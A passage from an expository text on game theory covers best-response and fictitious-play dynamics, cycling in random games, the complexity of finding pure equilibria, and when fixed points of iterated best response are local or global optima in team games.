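Step 4 restores the starting position, so the run repeats forever. A different order of moves would not end the cycle, because only the loser has a reason to move.

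If every equilibrium of a game is mixed, a run of pure best responses never reaches one, because it leads only to combinations of pure strategies. Allowing mixed best responses makes little difference because, as in the café game, a player is willing to randomise only when the other's probabilities are exactly right. Here, any small departure from those probabilities starts the cycle.

Over a full cycle, each coin shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but this is a coincidence. If Mia won 3 from Dan for a match on heads, the cycle would be the same, but in equilibrium each player would show heads only a third of the time.

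### Averaging past play

Fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the other's past choices, finds the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Suppose both players show heads in the first round, choose simultaneously from then on, and keep the same side when indifferent. They cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails, staying at them for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 rounds, and then two rounds longer each time. After t rounds, a stay lasts only about 2√t rounds, so it has less and less effect on the average. After 10,000 rounds, each player's share of heads is within about one percentage point of 50%.

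Julia Robinson proved in 1951, the year Brown proposed the method, that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes Brown's method as the first of many procedures that converge in such games. But only the averages converge, while Mia and Dan keep switching sides forever.

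A continuous version shows why the zero-sum condition matters. Let A be the table of Mia's payoffs, x and y the two players' average strategies, and a and b their current best responses to those averages. The averages move towards the best responses, so dx/dt = a − x and dy/dt = b − y. The total that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses is

V = a·Ay − x·Ab,

and it changes at the rate

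dV/dt = a·A(b − y) − (a − x)·Ab = −V.

The two a·Ab terms cancel because Dan loses whatever Mia's best response wins against his. V therefore shrinks exponentially to zero, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

In other games these terms may not cancel, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can then fail. In his example, each of two players chooses 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the same number as the second. The second player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the number after the first player's, where 1 comes after 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

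If both start with 1 and break ties as Mia and Dan do, the stays last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. The later stays are each about one and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest stay always makes up around a third of all play and the averages never settle. After 184 rounds, 63% of the second player's choices have been 2, and after 427 rounds, 61% have been 3.

### How often random two-player games cycle

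Shapley constructed his game to make fictitious play fail, so it is little evidence of how common cycles are. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common they are under iterated best response by drawing every payoff independently from one continuous distribution. All patterns of best responses are then equally likely. With two players and two strategies each, there are 16 patterns, and two of them are the Matching Pennies cycle, one in each direction. A run therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability 7/8.

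When each player has m strategies, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m) for large m. The exact formula gives 48% for ten strategies and about 17% for a hundred. All other runs end in cycles, usually in games that have a pure equilibrium, since about 63% of large random games have at least one.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. The first time a player faces a particular strategy, its best response is equally likely to be any of its m strategies. Typically, after a number of moves proportional to √m, a player returns to a strategy it has already used, and the run begins to repeat. The run is at an equilibrium only if the player repeats its most recent strategy rather than one of the many it used earlier.

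Two-player runs are more likely to reach an equilibrium when players accept any improving move, called a better response, instead of always choosing the best one. Heinrich and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that better responses almost always reach a pure equilibrium in large random two-player games that have one. Best response gives a player only one move to choose, so two players can easily get trapped in a cycle, whereas better responses usually offer several ways out.

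Payoffs in a random game need not be independent. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares five kinds of random game with n strategies for each player. In the table below, aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the two players' payoffs when the first plays strategy i and the second plays strategy j. The cycle counts are approximations for large n and include each pure equilibrium as a cycle.

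| Kind of game | Payoff rule | Expected pure equilibria | Expected cycles | Typical longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | 1 | ½ ln n | of order √n |
| Antisymmetric | bᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ | 1 − 1/n | ½ ln n | of order √n |
| Zero-sum | bᵢⱼ = −aᵢⱼ | nearly 0 | ½ ln n | of order √n |
| Symmetric | bᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ | 2 − 1/n | ¾ ln n | of order √n |
| Common-payoff | bᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ | n²/(2n − 1) | n²/(2n − 1) | equilibria only |

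When two players have 1,000 strategies each, a random game with independent payoffs has only three or four cycles on average, counting each equilibrium as a cycle. A random common-payoff game of the same size has about 500 equilibria and no other cycles. With n strategies per player, a cell is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest of the 2n − 1 payoffs in its row and column. Each of the n² cells has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of this, which gives about n/2 equilibria on average. Iterated best response therefore always stops in a common-payoff game, but it can stop at any of hundreds of equilibria.

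A small amount of common interest is enough to prevent most cycles. Karelas and colleagues report a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini about games in which the two players' payoffs are equal with probability p and independent otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, best responses almost always reach a pure equilibrium once the game is large enough.

### The order of moves with many players

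With two players, moving in random order gives the same chance of success as taking turns but takes about twice as long, because a second consecutive turn for the same player changes nothing. With three or more players, the order of moves can determine the result.

Heinrich and colleagues proved that when players take turns in a fixed order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players grows, or as the number of strategies grows for at least two players. If q is the smallest number of combinations of the others' strategies that any player can face, the probability with n players is at most 6n√(ln q)/√q.

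When players move in random order and each has two strategies, the procedure almost always reaches a pure equilibrium in large random games that have one. Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong proved that the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of players grows. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so the procedure succeeds in about 63% of them overall. Heinrich and colleagues simulated 10,000 games of each size with more strategies per player and found about the same success rate, but they did not prove it.

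The difference has the same cause as in the umpire's game, where a fixed rotation kept giving the umpire his turn at the wrong moment. Heinrich and colleagues also tried partly random orders, in which the players repeat a fixed list of turns that includes some random extra ones. With longer lists, play reached equilibrium more often, but successful runs took more steps.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) explains why random order works so well. It calls a game connected if the game has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead to every pure equilibrium from any combination of strategies that isn't one. Among games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected tends to about 1.3% with three players, and about 0.002% with four, as the number of strategies grows. As the number of players increases, this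 share tends to zero however many strategies each player has. In contrast, almost no two-player games with many strategies are connected.

Large random games nearly always contain cycles. About 37% of these games have no pure equilibrium, so the procedure can never stop. In the others, if there are three or more players, there is nearly always a way out of the cycles, and the procedure will eventually take it if players move in random order. But in a connected game, every equilibrium can be reached from every combination that is not itself an equilibrium, so if there are several equilibria, a good starting point cannot guarantee a good result.

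### Uncoupled rules

Matching Pennies shows that iterated best response can fail, but not whether some other rule always succeeds. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no rule in a very broad class, called uncoupled rules, is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs.

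One of their examples has three players with two strategies each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each strategy with probability 1/2. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability must move to a nearby value y to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 1/2.

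A rule that converges in the changed game must keep player 1 still at (y, 1/2, 1/2). Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 still at that point in the original game, where y is a deviation from equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so a player who is slightly off 1/2 does not move back while the other two are at 1/2. This means that the diagonal of the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium is zero. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, but an equilibrium that attracts all nearby points at an exponential rate needs eigenvalues whose real parts are all negative.

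The theorem assumes that players adjust continuously and smoothly, without randomness, and respond only to current strategies. It also assumes that the equilibrium attracts nearby points in this strong sense, but it doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the earlier failures, starting with Shapley's, may be due to players not knowing each other's payoffs rather than to best responses themselves.

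It also leaves room for convergence in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum and potential games. In a common-payoff game, all players have the same payoffs, so each player already knows the others'. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be certain to reach a pure equilibrium if there is one. Players who remember only one period cannot be certain of this in every game, but Johnston and colleagues prove that they can be in almost all games with many players.

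### A theorem without the information limit

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information. They found a two-player game, with three strategies per player, in which every continuous, deterministic rule fails even if the players know everything about the game. The theorem mainly requires that a player at an equilibrium stay there, and that convergence come with a function that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them.

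The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Suppose a rule led to this loop from every starting point. After enough time, it would have moved the whole strategy space into a thin ring around the loop. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk to a point within it. Applying the rule to every stage of this shrinking would move all the stages into the ring and leave the original loop where it was. The loop could then be shrunk to a point inside the ring, but the hole in the middle makes this impossible, so no such rule exists.

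Games with such continuous sets of equilibria are extremely rare, and Milionis and colleagues show that typical two-player games have a convergent rule. Under this rule, all players move straight toward one preselected equilibrium. This is hardly learning, since someone must find the equilibrium before play starts. The theorem also does not cover random rules. If the players keep jumping to random points, they will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

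It is still unknown whether a useful rule exists for typical games. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that if a convergent rule had steps that were quick to compute in every game, then finding a Nash equilibrium would also be quick. Most computer scientists doubt that equilibria can always be found quickly. The paper proves the conjecture for rules that move directly toward one equilibrium. The general case is hard to prove because a rule with quick steps might need exponentially many of them, and so still be slow to find an equilibrium.

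### Exponentially long runs in potential games

A potential function rules out cycles, but runs can still be very long. Suppose 20 players each have a switch that is on or off. The switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, which can be listed so that each differs from the one before by a single switch. Every player's payoff is the current setting's position in the list. If the players start at the first setting and move in an unlucky order, they visit every setting before they stop at the last one. In the standard version of such a list, called a Gray code, the first and last settings also differ by only one switch, so a different first move would have ended the run in one step.

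Durand and Gaujal (2016), in *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*, show that best response in a potential game with N players and A strategies each takes exactly N·Aᴺ⁻¹ turns in the worst case, including turns in which a player changes nothing. For 20 players with two strategies each, this is about 10.5 million turns.

A payoff table for the switch game would need over a million entries, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a run can be equally long. The problem is harder in congestion games, where a short list of roads and their costs can describe a game with a huge number of strategy combinations. A useful method must finish in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of that list.

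Computer scientists study such problems through a class called PLS, for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, each candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours. There must be fast algorithms to produce a first candidate, to compute a candidate's value, and either to find a better neighbour or to establish that there is none. The task is to find any local optimum, meaning a candidate with no better neighbour, and methods other than step-by-step improvement are allowed. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game belongs to PLS. The candidates are combinations of strategies, two candidates are neighbours if they differ in only one player's strategy, and a candidate's value is Rosenthal's sum.

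Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game is PLS-complete. Every problem in PLS can be translated quickly into a congestion game whose equilibria yield local optima of the original problem. A fast method for finding pure equilibria in all congestion games would therefore solve every problem in PLS quickly, but nobody has found one.

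A congestion game can represent the problem of dividing party guests between two rooms when each pair of guests has some level of mutual dislike. Each pair has one resource in each room, whose cost is zero with one user and the pair's level of dislike with two. A guest who enters a room uses that room's resource for every pair they belong to, so their total cost is their total dislike of the other people there. Finding a division in which no guest can lower their cost by switching rooms is the same as the local maximum cut problem, which is PLS-complete.

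The translations also preserve long paths. Some congestion games have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so no order of moves reaches one quickly. Fabrikant and colleagues found a fast way to compute an equilibrium when all drivers share the same start and destination. It minimises Rosenthal's sum by solving a network flow problem instead of following the drivers' best responses.

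Accepting an approximate result can also avoid the long runs. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* considers players who move only when they can cut their cost by more than a fixed fraction. If one extra user can multiply a resource's cost by at most a fixed factor, and every player regularly gets a chance to move, the total cost soon comes close to a known bound on how bad an equilibrium can be. The paper also proves that this guarantee does not hold for exact best responses, because players can make exponentially many moves for tiny gains. The party game does not meet the cost condition, because a second user raises a cost from zero.

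Worst cases may be rare in practice. Durand and Gaujal found that in random potential games, best response takes an average of about 1.78 turns per player to reach equilibrium, or roughly 36 turns for 20 players, regardless of the number of strategies. The average number of different combinations visited grows only as the logarithm of the number of players. They also proved that best response reaches equilibrium faster in these games than any other local search. According to Heinrich and colleagues, fixed rotation is on average the fastest order in random potential games, but in large random games without a potential it almost always ends in a cycle.

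These runs are short because the potentials of different combinations in a random potential game are independent. Each best response picks the highest of several independent values, so after a few moves the players are unlikely to find anything higher. In a congestion game, the delay on one road affects the potentials of a vast number of combinations, so those potentials are closely related. The average run length over random potentials is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular run will take.

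## In what sense a fixed point is a local optimum

In a finite common-payoff game, iterated best response always stops, but it can stop far below the best payoff the players could reach together.

### The argument

No step can lower the shared payoff, because the player who moves could have kept its current strategy.

Iterated best response stops only at a joint plan where no player can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone. Such a plan is called a person-by-person optimum. In a common-payoff game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, because whatever one player gains, the whole team gains.

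A joint deviation, in which two or more players change at the same time, may still raise the payoff. When Ruth and Omar are both at café B, they get 6, but they would get 10 if both moved to A.

The stopping point therefore need not be a global optimum, meaning a joint plan with the highest payoff. The procedure also cannot leave that point, because every route from (B, B) to (A, A) that moves one friend at a time passes through a payoff of 0, and the procedure never makes a move that lowers the payoff.

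Only the claim about joint deviations depends on the particular game. It fails, for example, in teams whose payoff is a smooth concave function of the players' choices.

The best joint strategy is always a possible stopping point. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* explains that common payoffs rank all joint strategies on one scale, so some deterministic joint strategy is at least as good as every other, and no player can improve on it alone. If the procedure stops at a worse joint strategy, the cause is its starting point, the order in which the players moved, and how they broke ties.

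### Two objections

Players can get stuck even when they share a goal and neither has a reason to resist the better plan, because a best response takes the other player's strategy as given. Ruth is therefore right to stay at B while Omar is there. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes the same problem in programs that learn by trial and error. Two such programs may have learned the value of every joint action, including one better than their current choice, and still have only a small and shrinking chance of leaving that choice. Players who can agree on a plan beforehand would not get stuck this way, but they would not be using iterated best response.

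In iterated best response, "local" refers to how many players change strategy at once, not to how large the change is. Each player searches its entire strategy space at every move, so a fixed point survives any change by one player, however large, which a stopping point of gradient ascent may not. If two players have a thousand strategies each, only 1,999 of the million joint plans differ from the current one in at most one player's strategy. The procedure stops when none of these is better, even if some of the other 998,001 are. With ten players and ten strategies each, only 91 of the ten billion joint plans differ from the current one in at most one player's strategy.

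### Four kinds of optimum

Requiring that a plan withstand changes by small groups is a stronger condition than person-by-person optimality but a weaker one than global optimality. *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* (2016) defines a k-equilibrium as a joint strategy from which no group of at most k players can deviate so that every member gains. When k is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium. In a common-payoff game, the members of a group all gain or all lose, so a k-equilibrium is a plan that no change by up to k players improves. When k equals the number of players, it is a global optimum.

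Players can also make small changes to their probabilities. A joint plan is a local maximum in mixed strategies if no sufficiently small change in these probabilities, by any number of players at once, raises the expected payoff. Every such local maximum is a person-by-person optimum, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities. If a player would gain 5 by switching completely to another strategy, shifting 1% of the probability to it gains 0.05. So any player who could gain by a large change could also gain by an arbitrarily small one.

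The reverse does not hold, as the café game's mixed equilibrium shows. Each friend goes to A with probability 3/8, for an expected payoff of 3.75. If Ruth changes her probability to 3/8 + x and Omar changes his to 3/8 + y, the expected payoff becomes

3.75 + 16xy.

If only one player changes their probability, xy is zero and the payoff stays the same. If both raise it by 0.1, the payoff rises to 3.91. If one raises it by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the payoff falls to 3.59. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, not a local maximum.

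Withstanding changes by small groups is also different from withstanding small changes by everyone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes ten robots that each choose action a, b or c. They receive 1 if all choose a, slightly more (say 1.1) if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. When all ten choose a, no change by up to nine robots helps, and neither does any small change in the probabilities of all ten. To do better, all ten must switch completely, one to b and the rest to c.

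For the opposite case, suppose three players each have a switch, and they receive 1 if all three switches are on and 0 otherwise. With all switches off, no change by one or two players helps. But if each player turned their switch on with probability 0.1, the expected payoff would rise from 0 to 0.001.

| Joint plan | Payoff | Best possible | Can one player's change help? | Can a change by two help? | Can a small change in everyone's probabilities help? |
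|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both friends at A | 10 | 10 | no | no | no |
| Both friends at B | 6 | 10 | no | yes | no |
| Both friends at A with probability 3/8 | 3.75 | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| Ten robots all choosing a | 1 | 1.1 | no | no | no |
| Three switches all off | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |

All five plans are fixed points.

### Ties and plateaus

If each player in a finite game would strictly lose by changing alone from a pure equilibrium, that equilibrium is a local maximum in mixed strategies. When players each shift a small probability ε to other strategies, the losses from solo changes are proportional to ε, while any gain from two players changing together is at most proportional to ε², so the losses are larger when ε is small.

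A player who deviates alone loses nothing if the new action gives the same payoff as the old one. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, two players each choose a, b or c. Both receive 1 if either of them chooses a, slightly more (again, say 1.1) if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. At (a, a), a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses. But if one player shifts a tenth of its probability to b and the other shifts a tenth to c, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.001.

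As in Nash's 1951 example, the players can leave the fixed point if the tie rule lets a player switch between equally good strategies. One player can switch to b without lowering their own payoff, and the other's best response is then c, which brings them to 1.1.

When players choose from a continuous range, equilibria can form a whole plateau. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, study the heating game on networks, where two neighbours whose heating substitutes perfectly (δ = 1) are in equilibrium at any levels that add up to 1. They have the same best responses as if both received the potential

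P = s − s²/2,

where s is the total of the two levels. P is highest wherever s = 1, so the equilibria form a level ridge. A small disturbance can leave the neighbours at a different point on the ridge, and no single point attracts everything near it. The ridge as a whole does.

Such plateaus are common in these games. When δ = 1, at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million ten-player networks that Bervoets and Faure checked have one.

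Their main general result is for the continuous process in which all players move gradually towards their best responses. They prove that a connected set of equilibria is an attractor, meaning that it draws in play from every nearby starting point, exactly when every point in the set is a local maximum of the potential. The potential rises along every path outside the equilibria, so play that starts at a nearby point with a higher potential than the set can never reach it. If every nearby point outside the set has a lower potential, play climbs until it reaches the set.

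An example with three neighbours in a row shows what this rules out. With δ = 1, there is one equilibrium where only the middle neighbour heats, at level 1, and another where only the outer two do. The potential is 1/2 at the first and 1 at the second. If both outer neighbours raise their levels to 0.01 at the first equilibrium, the middle neighbour's best response is 0.98. The outer two then respond with 0.02 each, and the middle one lowers its level to 0.96. The departure from the first equilibrium keeps doubling until only the outer two are heating.

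The middle neighbour's equilibrium is a person-by-person optimum of the potential. Each player has only one best response there, so ties cannot explain the escape. The earlier comparison of ε with ε² applied to probabilities in finite games, but here the players choose levels directly. An outer neighbour who raises their level alone to ε loses only ε²/2, and a matching change by the others can outweigh that loss.

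Bervoets and Faure also show that the attractors are the same when players best-respond one at a time in random order, but the attractors may differ when players make large simultaneous moves. For example, suppose two neighbours with δ = 1 start at levels 0.6 and 0.3 and revise together. They move to 0.7 and 0.4, then back to 0.6 and 0.3, and repeat this cycle forever. These proofs cover network games with this kind of best response and do not extend to every potential game.

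### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised the climbing game to test programs that learn to cooperate. A row agent chooses a0, a1 or a2, a column agent chooses b0, b1 or b2, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the agents start at (a2, b2), with a payoff of 5. The column agent can raise this to 6 by switching to b1. The row agent's best response is then a1, which gives 7. The procedure stops at (a1, b1) because any change by one agent alone would lower the payoff. Both would have to switch to reach the 11 at (a0, b0), and if only one of them did, they would get −30.

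The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment took the same path. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. At first the agents explore almost at random. Against a partner who chooses each action equally often, a2 gives the row agent an average of 3.67, while a0 gives −6.33 and a1 gives −7.67. The column agent does best with b2, so the agents begin at (a2, b2).

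The later moves took much longer than two turns of best response. By the time the column agent switched to b1, the row agent had seen b2 so often that it needed many more rounds to update its expectations. Exploration did not raise their payoff from 7 to 11 either. Against a partner who plays only b0 or b1, a0 is the row agent's best response only if the partner plays b0 more than 77% of the time.

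A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting strategies from which the procedure ends at that point. If the row agent moves first, its move depends only on the column agent's current strategy, so a start at b0 leads to 11 and a start at b1 or b2 leads to 7. If the column agent moves first, a start at a0 leads to 11 and a start at a1 or a2 leads to 7. Under each order, three of the nine pure starting combinations end at the better equilibrium. Four combinations end at 7 whichever agent moves first, and for four others the result depends on the order.

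Mixed starting strategies make the better basin smaller. If the column agent plays b0 with probability q₀ and b1 with probability q₁, the row agent's best response is a0 only when

16q₀ − 31q₁ > 5.

This holds for about 16% of the column agent's possible mixed strategies. When the column agent moves first, the corresponding figure is about 18%, so more than four fifths of random mixed starts end at the worse equilibrium. In the café game, where the threshold is 3/8, the better equilibrium has the larger basin.

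Claus and Boutilier also tried a game with two equilibria worth 10 and one worth 2, in which the agents receive a penalty k if they choose actions from different equilibria worth 10. Against a random partner, the safe action, which belongs to the equilibrium worth 2, averages 2/3 and each of the others averages (10 + k)/3, so the safe action has the higher average when k is below −8. In their simulations, the agents became less likely to reach a payoff of 10 as the penalty grew.

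*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) reports the same tendency in many newer algorithms and also traces it to early, nearly random exploration. Both games are still common tests, though researchers use "local optimum" loosely in describing them. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the term for equilibria worse than the best one. *QSIM* (2026) also applies it to the plan worth 5 in the climbing game, although the column agent can raise that to 6 by changing only its own action.

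### How large the loss can be

The ratio between the best payoff and the one the procedure reaches has no upper limit. If meeting at café A were worth 10,000, (B, B) would still be an equilibrium with a payoff of 6, and the same would be true for any larger payoff at A.

This example overstates the danger, because a larger prize also enlarges its own basin. With a prize of 10,000, Ruth would go to A if there were even a 0.06% chance of finding Omar there. Penalties for failing to coordinate shrink the basin. If the best payoff in the climbing game were 1,100 and the two penalties were each −1,000,000, the best payoff would be about 157 times the 7 at the other equilibrium, but only about 0.1% of random mixed starts would lead to it. Increasing the best payoff further, and the penalties even faster, can make the ratio arbitrarily large and the basin arbitrarily small.

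The ratio also depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Adding 90 to every payoff in the café game turns 10 and 6 into 100 and 96 without changing any player's best response. A ratio is therefore informative only if zero has a real meaning, such as no profit or no passengers carried.

No step lowers the shared payoff, so a team that already has a reasonable plan can start from it without risking a worse result.

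### Teams that share one strategy

Designers of robot teams often give every robot the same policy, which greatly reduces the number of joint plans to search. The robots can still behave differently because each one acts on its own observations. Emmons and colleagues study local optima among these shared-policy plans.

A symmetry of a game is a way of exchanging players that leaves the payoffs unchanged. A symmetric plan gives the same strategy to all players who can be exchanged in this way. The main theorem is that in a common-payoff game, every local optimum among symmetric plans is a Nash equilibrium. This is surprising because local optimality here only rules out gains from small changes that all interchangeable players make together, while a Nash equilibrium rules out gains from a change of any size by one player alone.

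The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one of n interchangeable players could raise the payoff by g by switching to action a. Now let all n players switch to a with a small probability p each and otherwise act as before. The probability that exactly one of them switches is about np, and this brings the gain g. The probability that several switch is at most about n²p²/2, and this might bring a loss, say L. The expected change is then roughly

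npg − n²p²L/2,

which is positive when p is small enough. The players could therefore improve the plan by a small symmetric change, so it was not a local optimum among symmetric plans.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. If the taxis serve different groups the payoff is 2, and if both go to the same group it is 1. The best symmetric plan is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which gives 1.5. If the taxis' probabilities of going to work are 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, the payoff is

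1.5 − 2xy.

Neither taxi can raise the payoff alone, as the theorem requires. But the payoff rises if one becomes slightly more likely to go to work and the other slightly less likely.

Some symmetric equilibria are not local optima. In another version of the example, each group is large enough to need two taxis, so the payoff is 1 if both taxis go to the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but its expected payoff of 1/2 is the lowest of any symmetric plan. The café game's mixed equilibrium is also the worst plan in which Ruth and Omar use the same probability.

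By a further theorem, a symmetric local optimum also withstands small joint changes that break the symmetry if and only if nobody randomises, apart from degenerate cases such as those with too many ties. The ten robots that all choose a are therefore stable against such changes, and the coin-tossing taxis are not.

Suppose engineers train a shared policy until it reaches a symmetric local optimum. By the main theorem, they cannot then raise the payoff with a single step of iterated best response, which retrains one agent while the others keep the old policy. They have to change at least two agents. In the taxi example, if Mobile tosses a coin, the payoff is 1.5 whatever Auto does. If Auto switches to going to work anyway, Mobile's best response is to go home, and the payoff rises to 2. Letting an agent switch between equally good policies is therefore enough here, but it would not help the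 ten robots, because each would strictly lose by changing alone.

Engineers can also do better by requiring less symmetry. Emmons and colleagues place four robot butlers at the corners of a square, with a group of guests at each corner. Each butler holds food or drink, and guests can reach the butlers at their own corner and the two adjacent corners. A group with both food and drink adds 2 to the payoff, one with only drink adds 1, and one without drink adds nothing. If all four butlers must use the same strategy, their best strategy is to hold drink with probability 0.59, which gives a total of about 6.6. If only opposite butlers must use the same strategy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which gives the maximum of 8.

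The theorem's guarantee weakens gradually when its conditions hold only approximately. If an outside change alters each player's payoffs by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the plan. Each player also has little to gain by deviating from a plan that is only close to a symmetric local optimum. But the proof requires that players can shift a little probability onto any single action. Robots that draw their movements from a bell curve, for example, cannot do this.

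### Experiments on generated games

Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates test games, to see how often symmetric optima are unstable. They drew 100 games of each type and size, with two to five players and two to five actions. In the random games, payoffs ranged from −100 to 100. In the coordination games, payoffs were positive if all players chose the same action and negative otherwise.

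They searched each game for the best symmetric plan using both a standard local search algorithm and a model of evolution in which better actions become more common. They ran each method ten times from random starting points and treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum, since finding the true optimum is very hard in general.

In the random games, this best plan involved randomisation in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. By the theorem on joint changes, the plans that did are not local maxima once players can break the symmetry. In the coordination games, the best plan never involved randomisation.

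A single run found the best plan up to 93% of the time in the smallest random games, but as little as 24% of the time in the largest coordination games. At least one of ten runs found it in 87% or more of the games of every type and size. Restarts clearly help, though these figures may be too high, because the best known plan came from the same runs being scored. Restarts also help less than the average success rate of a single run suggests. In random games with five players and five actions, a single run of the local search succeeded 31% of the time. If every game were equally hard, ten runs would succeed in about 98% of games, but they succeeded in 91%, so some games must be much harder than others. These results come from two other methods, so the success rate of iterated best response may differ.

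In a last experiment, Emmons and colleagues took players at an unstable optimum and made their payoffs differ by the smallest possible amounts, in the most harmful way. When all players then best-responded at once, the average payoff fell by 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game. The taxi example shows how moving at once can lower the payoff. If both taxis come to prefer work very slightly and move together, they both go to work and the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. If Auto moves first and Mobile responds, Mobile goes home and the payoff rises to 2.

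## When a fixed point is the global optimum

In some teams, iterated best response cannot get stuck at a poor joint plan, because every person-by-person optimum is also a global optimum. The best-known conditions for this come from team theory, which studies groups that share a goal but have different information. Roy Radner proved in 1962 that it is enough for the shared payoff to be concave and differentiable in the players' actions, as long as no player's action affects what another player observes.

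### Radner's theorem

A function is concave if its value at the midpoint between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points, and likewise for any other weighted average. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and both receive u(x, y), which is concave and differentiable. If neither player can improve on (x\*, y\*) alone, both partial derivatives are zero there. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane, so for any other pair

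u(x, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) + (∂u/∂x)(x − x\*) + (∂u/∂y)(y − y\*) = u(x\*, y\*).

Because the objective is differentiable, the effect of a small joint change is roughly the sum of the effects of the individual changes, which are all zero. Because the objective is also concave, large joint changes can't improve it either.

The café game's expected payoff is differentiable in the two friends' probabilities but not concave. It is 10 at (A, A), 6 at (B, B), and 4 halfway between, when both friends toss fair coins. The payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in each friend's probability separately, but the theorem requires concavity in both together.

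When players have private information, a strategy gives an action for every observation. The condition on derivatives must then hold for almost every observation, given what the player expects after seeing it. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) states the theorem for costs, so it assumes convexity rather than concavity. It also assumes a lower bound on the expected cost and technical conditions that keep expectations finite. If the cost is strictly convex, the optimum is unique.

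Yüksel and Saldi also relax the theorem by allowing the cost to be non-convex in some states of the world, as long as it is convex when averaged over everything the players' pooled observations leave unknown.

The players must also be able to choose independently. Suppose two players share a budget of 1. One spends x, the other spends y, and both receive x + 2y. If x = 1, neither player can do better alone, because no budget is left for y. The payoff is then 1, although x = 0 and y = 1 would give 2.

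### A team with Gaussian information

Lena and Tom each run a bakery for the same family. Demand differs from its usual level by θ, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Lena observes s and Tom observes t, each of which is θ plus independent noise of variance 1. Lena changes her output by x, Tom changes his by y, and the family loses (x + y − θ)².

If Tom's strategy is y = bt, Lena expects both θ and t to be s/2, so her best response is

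x = (1 − b)s/2.

If Tom starts by ignoring his observation, Lena chooses s/2. Tom responds with t/4, Lena then chooses 3s/8, and both multipliers approach 1/3. The expected loss falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.344, and approaches 1/3.

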